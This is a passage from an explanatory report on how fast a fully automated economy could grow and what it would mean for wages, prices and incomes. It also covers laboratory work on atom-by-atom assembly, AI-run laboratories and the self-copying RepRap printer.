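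After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate, because people usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. For robots, they guess one to five doublings. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot population. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. Thirty doublings, enough to turn 100,000 robots into 100 trillion, would take just under six years.

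Davidson and Hadshar chose that endpoint from the supply of sunlight. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the Earth. If robots used 5% of that and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there would be enough for 10¹⁴ of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids ever made, or nine factors of ten. They then assume that each tenfold cut in the doubling time takes between one and five tenfold increases in production:

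- At five, the final doubling time is a few days.
- At three, it is a few hours.
- At one, it is less than a second.

No factory could double in less than a second, so the extrapolation must fail somewhere. It also wrongly equates lower cost with less time, since a cheaper factory uses fewer resources but its concrete takes just as long to set.

Davidson and Hadshar's final estimate of days to weeks rests mostly on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. But a fruit fly has poor closure, since it eats sugar and protein that other organisms have made. Duckweed, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also mentions, is a better example. It lives on light, air, water and minerals and can double in less than 48 hours, so some self-replicating systems can grow that fast from simple materials. But duckweed makes only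 more duckweed, and an industrial system would also have to make steel and computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to close that gap, so the fastest part of their forecast depends on something like the molecular machines that Drexler and Smalley argued about.

### The calculation from American industry

Comparing manufacturers' output with their own equipment leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, included these in a calculation published in AI Frontiers in August 2026. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and data on the equipment and buildings each one uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s and in 1945 used them to predict how much steel the United States would need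 in 1950. He was right to within a couple of percentage points.

The method is easiest to see with a single industry. Suppose machines worth $1 produce $0.70 of new machines a year, after replacing whatever wears out, and the owner puts every new machine to work at once. The stock then grows continuously at a rate of 0.7 a year, and its doubling time is

ln 2 / 0.7 = 0.693 / 0.7 ≈ 0.99 years

If the owner reinvests only half the output, the rate falls to 0.35 and the doubling time rises to about two years.

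With more than one industry, growth depends on the mix of machines. Suppose each machine tool makes two robots a year, while each robot makes only a quarter of a machine tool. The number of robots might grow quickly at first, but a shortage of tools would then slow it. In the long run both stocks grow at the same rate, √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71 a year, with nearly three robots for every tool. Doubling the speed of robot-making would raise the growth rate by only about 40%, because toolmaking would still be slow. Von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to find the maximum long-run growth rate for any number of industries.

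For the 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are such a small part of the total. Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and because extra factories are no use without extra workers. Robots would remove the shortage of workers, so this growth would not require new inventions.

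At the maximum rate, however, people get no consumer goods, because all the output goes into more machines, factories and power stations. If people consumed half the output, output would double every 20 months. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or between three and four doublings.

A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a more technical version of the calculation, asks who would buy all these goods once people had enough. The reply compares the economy to a player building automated factories on an alien planet, who doesn't need the native animals to buy anything. This is a fair answer if whoever controls the machines wants more machines, perhaps for an arms race, but a poor one if people are in control and mostly want houses and holidays.

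The one-year figure is less well supported than it looks from the dates of these studies. NASA's team chose that figure in advance. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest the method of comparing output with capital, so the two recent estimates share an approach as well as American data, and they could be wrong for the same reason.

One possible reason is that the tables record purchases in dollars. An entry for semiconductor equipment covers many different machines, including some that only one company in the world can make. Doubling spending would not immediately double the supply of those machines. The tables also describe factories staffed by people, so Binder has to assume that robots could take over every job without changing how much equipment a factory needs.

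Binder accepts that a few jobs might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers replaced by robots elsewhere could move into those jobs, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If output doubled every year, it would reach that limit in a little more than four years. Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then, but if they hadn't, the number of people would limit growth.

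Yearly doubling also would not start as soon as AI became good enough. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity takes about four. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first and might stay higher for the first few years.

### Ore, energy and heat

Miners dig the best ore first, so a much larger economy would have to use worse deposits. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, and that even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. If minerals took ten times as much effort to extract, mining would still be less than a tenth of the economy. If they took a hundred times as much, mining would be about half of the economy, and growth would slow a great deal.

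Automated industry could soon run short of copper. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine solar panels covering an area equal to 2% of the oceans, which they calculate would provide more than 100 times the energy people use now. With present designs, the panels and their wiring would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as known and estimated undiscovered deposits contain combined. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than that, but at an average concentration of 0.006%. Extracting a tonne from average rock would require processing about 17,000 tonnes, roughly a hundred times as much as at a typical mine today. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining technology or substitutes, and aluminium can already replace copper in many cables. Freitas and Zachary's simplified lunar factory likewise used common elements wherever possible.

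Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would warm the climate. He estimates that the doubling time without fossil fuels would be closer to two years than one. Solar power has its own limit, because each panel has to generate the energy needed to make the next. Current panels take very roughly a year to do this, so industry running on solar power couldn't double every week unless someone invented far better panels.

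Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 0.01% as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight, so Davidson and Hadshar's 5% would be 500 times present use. Industry that doubled every year would reach that level in nine years. Getting that energy from nuclear fission or fusion would add about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, around five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add much less, because they mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels on pale desert would absorb more than the sand did.

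Moving industry into space would avoid the heat, but the first factories there would face the closure problem that NASA's team studied. On Earth, industry could grow perhaps several hundredfold before reaching physical limits, but at these speeds it would reach them within about a decade.

### Construction, permits and faulty designs

New factories can't help to build others until they are finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual time for a power station or high-tech factory at one to three years, although Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. If machines would otherwise grow at a rate *r*, and each new one takes *L* years to start work, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

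*g* = *r* e^(−*gL*)

For the industry whose machines produce 70% of their own value a year, the delays have these effects:

| Delay before new machines start work | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |

Even a three-year construction delay does not prevent exponential growth. Binder similarly finds that construction delays leave the doubling time well under two years, partly because most equipment takes less time to install than a building takes to construct. But delays matter far more when growth is fast. With a one-year delay, machines that could otherwise double in less than four days would take almost three months. Davidson and Hadshar's final doubling times are possible only if construction takes days.

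Permits can add years to the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that slow permits would become extremely expensive, and that any country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry. Binder makes the same argument about American states, and the special economic zones in *AI 2027* rely on it too. But a country that waives every permit may still need to buy chips or lithography machines abroad. If the sellers limit exports, its growth becomes linear, like that of a lunar factory with a fixed number of rockets. Only a country or alliance with nearly complete closure could ignore other countries' rules.

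Finally, new designs often fail when people first use them. Suppose a robot contains a gearbox that wears out after 18 months. If the robot population doubles every year, it will have nearly tripled before the first gearbox fails, and every robot will contain the same fault. The factories will then have to repair robots instead of building more.

Binder avoids part of this problem by assuming production methods that already work. But those methods work with people in the building who notice a strange noise or a bad smell and stop the line. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could design much better experiments, run many at once and replace some with simulations, though they accept that some experiments have to be done in sequence. Engineers can also run a gearbox hotter and harder than normal to make it fail sooner, but they have to know what kind of failure they are looking for.

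## Economic models of production without human labour

Binder allowed that people might still have to do one task in twenty after robots had taken over the rest. Economists pay close attention to such remaining tasks, because a few of them can determine how much an automated economy produces and what its workers earn.

### The last task

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. For example, a workshop might make a bicycle frame in 100 consecutive one-hour tasks.

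| Tasks that machines do instantly | Hours per frame | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 98 | 2 | 50 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

In a workshop where a job consists of 100 one-hour tasks, automating the first task saves 1% of the time, while automating the 99th doubles the speed. But as long as a person still spends an hour on one task, the workshop can never work more than 100 times as fast as it did originally. Automating that last task removes the limit, and output then depends on materials and energy. If the mill can supply only 500 times as much steel tube as before, output stops at 500 times the old level.

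At Stanford, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that workers or machines complete, total output in their simplest example is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below 1, which makes every task essential. If σ is ½, the formula becomes

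Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

which is how the hours add up in the workshop. Even with unlimited amounts of every other task, output can be no larger than the amount of the scarcest one.

Weak links help to explain why computers have not already transformed economic growth. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that the computer on a typical desk has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive".

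Most of the benefit of automation seems to come from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti studied total factor productivity, which is output relative to the workers and machines that produce it, in American private business between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that 87% of its growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over a new task after 1950. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

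In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad pattern of the past. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, automation eventually removes the last weak links, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, would have to become the new limit.

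Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come late, because machines must first take over the vast majority of weak links. A slow start could therefore mislead forecasters. In the workshop, automating half the tasks only doubles the speed, and extrapolating from that half would badly underestimate the effect of automating the rest.

### Why wages might rise and then collapse

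Automation can raise wages while some tasks still need people. If making a frame takes 100 one-hour tasks and machines do 99 of them, an hour of human work produces a whole frame instead of a hundredth of one, so the workshop's owner can afford to pay far more for it. Once a machine can do the last task too, the owner has no reason to pay a worker more than the machine costs.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model both a rise and a fall in wages. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do only the tasks below a threshold, which rises over time. For those tasks, one unit of machinery does the same work as one worker.

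Let *K* be the amount of machinery, *L* the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers earn more than machines as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Wages collapse before machines can do every task. With ten units of machinery for every worker, the turning point comes when machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. After that, there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, so some have to take work that machines can also do. Competition between workers then pulls every wage down to the cost of renting a machine.

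In one example with that much machinery, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Workers end up earning the same as they would with no automation, although output is eleven times as high.

Investment in more machinery raises the turning point, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate it under several assumptions:

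| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain | Grows about 2% a year | Rise indefinitely |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but never all | Grows fast at first | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
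| As in the first scenario, but production also needs land or minerals in fixed supply | Eventually stagnates | Peak after about 10 years |

The 5- and 20-year timelines come from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The model calculates how wages would change if his estimate were correct, but provides no evidence that it is.

The last row is the most surprising, because wages fall although people always have tasks that only they can do. Each new machine has less land or ore to work with than the one before, so investors earn less and eventually stop adding machinery. Automation continues, overtakes investment after about 25 years, and reduces wages to the cost of a machine. Korinek and Suh get this result even though land and minerals account for only a tenth of all income.

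Korinek and Suh are more optimistic about automated research. If machines also do the inventing, productivity rises throughout the economy, and even workers who earn no more than a machine could see their pay rise quickly. Korinek and Suh expect both automated research and the scarcity of land and minerals to matter, but they do not combine the two in one model.

Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people, or slow automation down. In the 20-year scenario, a government maximizing wages would start slowing automation after year 14. Wages would then keep growing exponentially, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

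### An economy that doesn't need workers

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that people will discover how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that computing power will then grow without limit. For physical jobs, he counts the energy machines use as part of the computing.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. The economy can grow indefinitely without any more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, design and, Restrepo suggests, perhaps academic economics. He proves that machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, though people may still help with it. Some supplementary work may stay with people because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

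People would still earn something, because computing power has other uses. If it took £4 worth of computing to replace an hour of a frame builder's work, the builder could earn up to £4 an hour. The same cap applies to work that machines leave to people, since employers would automate it if wages rose any higher. Wages therefore stop keeping up with the economy, and workers' share of total income approaches zero. Restrepo puts an upper limit on that share:

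labour's share ≤ *H* / (*Q* + *H*)

Here *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers and *Q* is the computing power that exists. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, so together those computers would equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. For eight billion people, the formula guarantees a labour share below 1% only after computing power has grown by a factor of eight million to 800 million. The share could fall much sooner if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to replace each worker.

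Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn the old wages. But he acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs land or another scarce input, because its members would have to outbid the automated economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, although workers who own no land could be worse off.

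His comparison also starts from an economy that uses no computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that workers might not gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Even if total wages rose, some workers could lose a great deal. Restrepo expects gradual changes if computing power is scarce. If computing power is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, a single discovery could cut the pay of a whole occupation at once.

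Thompson and colleagues also doubt that machines will soon do everything cheaply. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score in August 2025 was 16% and people averaged 62%. They thought AI might need vastly more computing to overtake people, but by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

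Restrepo's result on labour's share depends on machines being able to do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if one essential kind of physical work always needs people. Suppose output depends on mental work *X*c and physical work *X*p in this way:

*Y* = *A* × *X*c^(1−β) × *X*p^β

Workers then keep a share β of all income (20% if β is 0.2), however much mental work machines do. In one of Korinek and Suh's cases, where tasks are harder to substitute for one another and investment keeps ahead of automation, labour's share rises towards 100%. Whether workers receive nearly all income or almost none can therefore depend on whether a few human tasks remain.

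*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes checking the machines' work as a task of this kind. It argues that if companies use AI agents faster than people can verify the results, the economy will fill up with output that only looks useful, so people "will indeed be missed". The argument is more convincing for legal advice than for bicycles, because a machine can test a frame by bending it until it cracks. Someone still has to decide whether that was the right test, but Restrepo assumes that machines could decide that too.

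### Would goods become free?

The argument that goods will become free once labour is free depends on the claim that every cost of a bicycle, including the steel and the furnaces, can be traced back to somebody's wages. But the owners of ore and land would still charge for them. Machine time would also have an opportunity cost if, for example, a robot that spends an hour making a bicycle frame could have made a solar panel instead.

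Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks what happens to the price of scarce things when manufactured goods become very cheap. The idea is easiest to see on an island that has 100 units of energy a year and a fixed amount of land. People can use the energy directly, for instance as heating, or factories can turn it into goods. In Song's model, people divide what they don't spend on goods between land and direct energy use in fixed proportions. If they split it equally, and all prices are in units of energy, then

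total land rent = 100 − energy spent on goods

Suppose the islanders spend 50 units on goods, and automation then makes goods ten times cheaper:

| What people do | Energy spent on goods | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 50 |
| Buy twice as many goods | 10 | 90 |
| Buy ten times as many goods | 50 | 50 |
| Buy twelve times as many goods | 60 | 40 |

If people buy only twice as many goods, they have a lot of energy left over, and they use some of it to bid for land. Rents nearly double, so bicycles are cheap but housing is expensive. If people buy ten times as many goods, the factories use as much energy as before. Song therefore counts automated goods as abundant only if meeting demand for them takes a vanishing share of resources. A cost close to zero doesn't guarantee this, because people may respond by wanting far more.

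Rents seem more likely to rise with bicycles than with computing, because few people want ten bicycles, while people have bought far more computing as it has become cheaper. Song also shows that owning something in fixed supply doesn't always bring a high rent. The rent on a fixed stock of computers falls almost to zero if better technology lets them do more than anyone needs, but it stays high if there is a hard limit on how much they can produce.

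Song's figures come from simulations, not from data on real economies. The model keeps the amount of land fixed, but robots that built taller buildings and faster railways could create more good places to live and bring rents down. The model also assumes competition between producers, so it leaves out cases where a company without rivals charges £500 for a bicycle that costs £2 to make.

### Living without wages

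In *Life after work*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive. But they expect most people to become much richer, because people can also live on investments, rent and government payments. They compare the change to the end of child labour. Once machines had made families richer, parents no longer needed their children's wages, and societies came to see childhood as a time for school and play.

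Their other comparison is with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Robots would put everyone in the citizens' position. But the migrants do most of the work in the same rich economy and are not entitled to most of these benefits. Qataris live well because they have a legal claim on the country's wealth, and people in an automated economy would need a similar claim.

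Barnett and colleagues expect most people to have an income even if production no longer needs human labour. They regard a tenfold increase in GDP as a very conservative estimate, and calculate that it could give every American adult more than $150,000 a year. That would total about $40 trillion for roughly 270 million adults, or around 13% of an economy ten times the size of today's. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* similarly proposes giving workers "a small sliver" of the extra output.

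Barnett and colleagues assume that tax revenue would grow in proportion to GDP. The US government raises most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls, so if wages collapsed, Congress would have to tax capital much more heavily than it does now.

They also argue that even a small amount of capital would probably be enough for a comfortable retirement. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and someone loses a job that paid $50,000 a year. Replacing that income would take $250,000. A person with $50,000 could reach that sum in about nine years by reinvesting everything, a person with $1,000 would need about 30 years, and a person with nothing would never reach it. All of them would need something else to live on in the meantime. Falling prices would make the wait easier, but a rise in Song's rents would make it harder for anyone who doesn't own a home.

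Barnett and colleagues concede that people with almost no capital might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but they consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population. They expect social spending in rich countries to keep growing, as it has for a century, and they see existing welfare programmes as evidence that the wealthy can't prevent redistribution.

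That evidence comes from a period when employers needed workers' labour and governments needed their taxes. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain "overwhelming political power". Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it. Either would give people an income that didn't depend on what they already owned.

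Workers also have some influence because their savings help pay for new machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when owners could do without those savings. Before that point, very rapid automation could undermine itself by cutting the wages that people save from. Afterwards, income from machines is enough to finance further automation, even if workers save nothing.

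Edhan and Hellman also show why average pay could be misleading. If 100 people each earn £40,000 and automation leaves ten jobs that pay £60,000, average pay has risen by half, but total pay has fallen from £4 million to £600,000.

### Why Acemoglu expects much less

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, doubts that anything like full automation is close. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates the gain from AI over ten years with a short formula:

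gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu's result is a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over the decade. Writing in Fortune (2024), he put the share of tasks at 4.6%, which implies an average saving of about 14%. His estimate had changed little by June 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported it as a 0.55% gain in productivity, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks and raising GDP by 1–1.5%.

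Acemoglu argues that most studies test AI on easy, well-defined tasks, whereas much real work depends on context and judgment. Even when AI can do a job, a company may save little once it has paid to reorganise around the new system. In a July 2026 essay that the Chinese website Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published in translation, he gives speech recognition as an example. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking had reached 95% accuracy by 1997, yet consumers gained almost nothing from the technology over the next twenty years. The evidence so far supports him, since Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find only small effects on national productivity.

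AI improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026 while Acemoglu's estimate of the economic gains barely changed, so his case now depends mainly on companies adopting new technology slowly. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest gains for some years, but a weak reason to doubt that machines could eventually do everything. Acemoglu agrees that huge gains are possible with "something close to AGI", which he thinks is still some way off. He and Restrepo therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives.

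His formula also works only for small changes. For the workshop where machines do 99 of 100 tasks instantly, it would give a gain of 99%, or slightly less than double, when the workshop is actually 100 times as fast. The accuracy of the result also depends on the formula's two inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same formula with different inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel expect 0.7.

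Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) show this dependence in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by running one model with three different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even that scenario is far from complete automation. The model can't predict which rate of progress will occur, but it can show which expectations are inconsistent. In the model, for example, workers do not keep their present share of income if AI does half of all cognitive work by 2030.

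## Laboratory tests of self-copying machines and atom-by-atom assembly

Restrepo and other economists assume that machines could do every task, including making more machines. Researchers have tested small parts of that assumption in the laboratory by moving single atoms, printing many of a printer's parts, and building robots that grow by attaching spare modules. In each test, people supplied parts or materials the machine could not make, and often operated the machine too.

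### Moving single atoms

In 1989 two IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a cold metal surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface through the tiny current between it and a sharp tip, and can also drag atoms. The work took many hours, if not days, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms*. If it took ten hours, Drexler's billion-atom replicator would take more than 30,000 years to build at the same pace, instead of 17 minutes.

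Xenon atoms cling only weakly to metal, but an assembler would have to make and break strong chemical bonds. In 2003 researchers in Japan did this by mechanical force alone. They pressed a microscope tip gently onto silicon to pull out one chosen atom, and also put a single atom into a gap. Five years later, an "atomic pen" swapped atoms on its tip with atoms in the surface. It wrote the symbol Si in 12 silicon atoms, about ten times faster than earlier methods that pushed atoms sideways, according to Foresight Institute's *Mechanosynthesis with AFM as a step toward advanced nanotechnology*.

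Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* that the pen relied on a lucky combination of tin and silicon that does not carry over easily to other materials. They regard the tip as the main difficulty, because its exact shape is usually unknown and can change whenever it touches the surface. When they dropped copper atoms from a tip, they rarely got a run of single atoms, and a clump often followed. They did build a compact triangle of three copper atoms, which they could not make by pushing atoms sideways.

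### Building with carbon

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has avoided much of the trouble with tips by reversing the usual arrangement. Its microscope moves the workpiece, a flat piece of silicon. The tools are molecules that chemists make in advance and scatter over a second piece of silicon. Each molecule has three legs that bond to the surface, a stiff cage, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. Freitas and Merkle, who defended Drexler's approach against Jones, have co-written papers for the company.

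Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, introduced the method and used it to remove hydrogen atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add carbon. They placed each pair of carbon atoms as follows:

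1. They found a tool molecule that was standing upright.
2. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the workpiece, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond.
3. They raised the voltage to knock the iodine off the tool.
4. They lined up the tool with the gap, switched off the voltage and moved the two surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each step.
5. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled back. The bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the carbon stayed behind.
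6. They moved to a fresh tool molecule to inspect the result.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used similar tools on bare silicon, where the same molecule sometimes left carbon and sometimes removed a silicon atom. The team then replaced the germanium atom in the tool's cage with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, and the new version removed silicon every time.

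| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four carbon atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
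| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The last four operations make one small structure of eight carbon atoms. Multiplying their success rates gives about a 70% chance of completing it without a mistake. The largest pattern that Cowie and colleagues show contains 18 carbon atoms, and the longest chain has four.

These success rates are impressive for chemistry but much too low for an assembler. Carbon placement on prepared sites succeeds 93% of the time, and at that rate only about one in a thousand structures needing 100 steps would be free of errors. Drexler's small assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, and carbon placement fails about seven million times as often.

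Even 163 successes in a row can't show that a tool is reliable enough. A tool that failed nearly 2% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of such a run. To establish an error rate below one in 100 million with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 million operations without a failure.

They could also accept a higher error rate and correct the mistakes. In some of the silicon experiments, the tool knocked a second atom loose, and Blue and colleagues then removed it. But they had to inspect the surface to find it, which is slow. A process that takes an image after every movement cannot approach the million operations a second that Drexler assumed.

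Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the results support Drexler against Smalley. It appeared in a cryonics newsletter whose publishers hope such tools will one day repair frozen patients. The article is right about Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, because the carbon does come off the tool. But theory did not clearly predict this, since in simplified calculations the bond that had to break was slightly stronger than the one that had to hold.

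Smalley's objection about the short list of reactions still applies. The list now includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon. None of these reactions would make copper wire. All the work took place in a near-perfect vacuum, at 4 or 77 degrees above absolute zero.

Chemists have to make the tools, and each can be used only once. Biostasis lists reloading the tools and independent replication among the open questions. Replication is especially important because the company has filed patents, hopes to sell the technology and keeps the underlying data private.

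### Faster methods that do less

In 2026, researchers at MIT, Oak Ridge and other institutions described a much faster way of moving atoms. They used an electron beam to push columns of chromium atoms to new positions inside a crystal about 13 nanometres thick. The beam made more than 40,000 of these moves in about 40 minutes at room temperature, or roughly 17 a second. At that rate, a billion moves would take nearly two years.

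The electron beam rearranges atoms in an existing crystal, so it can't build an object from separate ingredients. In Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026), the microscopy expert Ludwig Bartels calls the scale "definitely an order of magnitude above what was possible before" but doubts that anyone will ever make computer chips this way. The likely uses are in quantum devices.

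Chemists have taken a different approach, using huge numbers of molecular machines at once. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built an assembly line from DNA. A DNA "walker" moved past three stations, each of which could either add a gold particle to the walker or not, so the line could make eight different products. The researchers had to supply the particles and add new DNA strands to make the walker take each step.

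Three years later, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecule that joins amino acids in a set order, somewhat as a ribosome does. A ring travels along a thread, picks up each amino acid it meets and adds it to a growing chain. Each join takes about 12 hours, whereas a ribosome makes about 20 a second. But the chemists ran around 10¹⁸ of these machines together, enough for more than 20 trillion joins a second.

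Leigh's machines can make molecules in large numbers, which a single microscope cannot. They are much less flexible than the microscope, because chemists must first put the amino acids on the thread in the right order, and each machine works only once. An assembler would need to control position as the microscope does and also produce in large numbers, and nobody has shown how to do both.

### Laboratories run by AI

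Software can speed up assembly by operating the microscope. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that arranges carbon monoxide molecules on copper. One program finds the molecules and another assigns each to a target position. An AI trained on earlier attempts sets the voltage, current and tip speed, and adjusts them as it works. The system built a large artificial lattice in which electrons behave as they do in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms.

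This automates a slow, delicate job, but the tip only slides finished molecules into place. Alonso Perez and colleagues think that manufacturing with atomic precision would also require software that interprets images, repairs the tip, corrects errors and chooses the next step. Researchers have automated several of these tasks separately.

In other laboratories, AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. One of these, A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has produced disputed results. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes and robots mixing, heating and X-raying the powders. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray results and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that in many cases the software had mistaken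 a known compound for a new one. The dispute was mainly about whether the software had correctly identified what the robots made.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using the AI model GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and the robots tested more than 36,000 of them. After six rounds, the cost was 40% below the previous best. The protein glows, so its yield is fairly simple to measure. However, the result covers only one protein, and people still had to handle reagents and help improve the procedure.

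These experiments support the claim that AI can take over much of the search for a better recipe once people have built and stocked the laboratory, but they do not test whether AI and robots could build one.

### A printer that prints printer parts

The most widely used machine that makes some of its own parts is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and others developed at the University of Bath. It prints plastic objects, including many of the plastic parts of another RepRap. The project's website calls RepRap a self-replicating machine, but explains that it makes "a kit of itself" that a person has to assemble.

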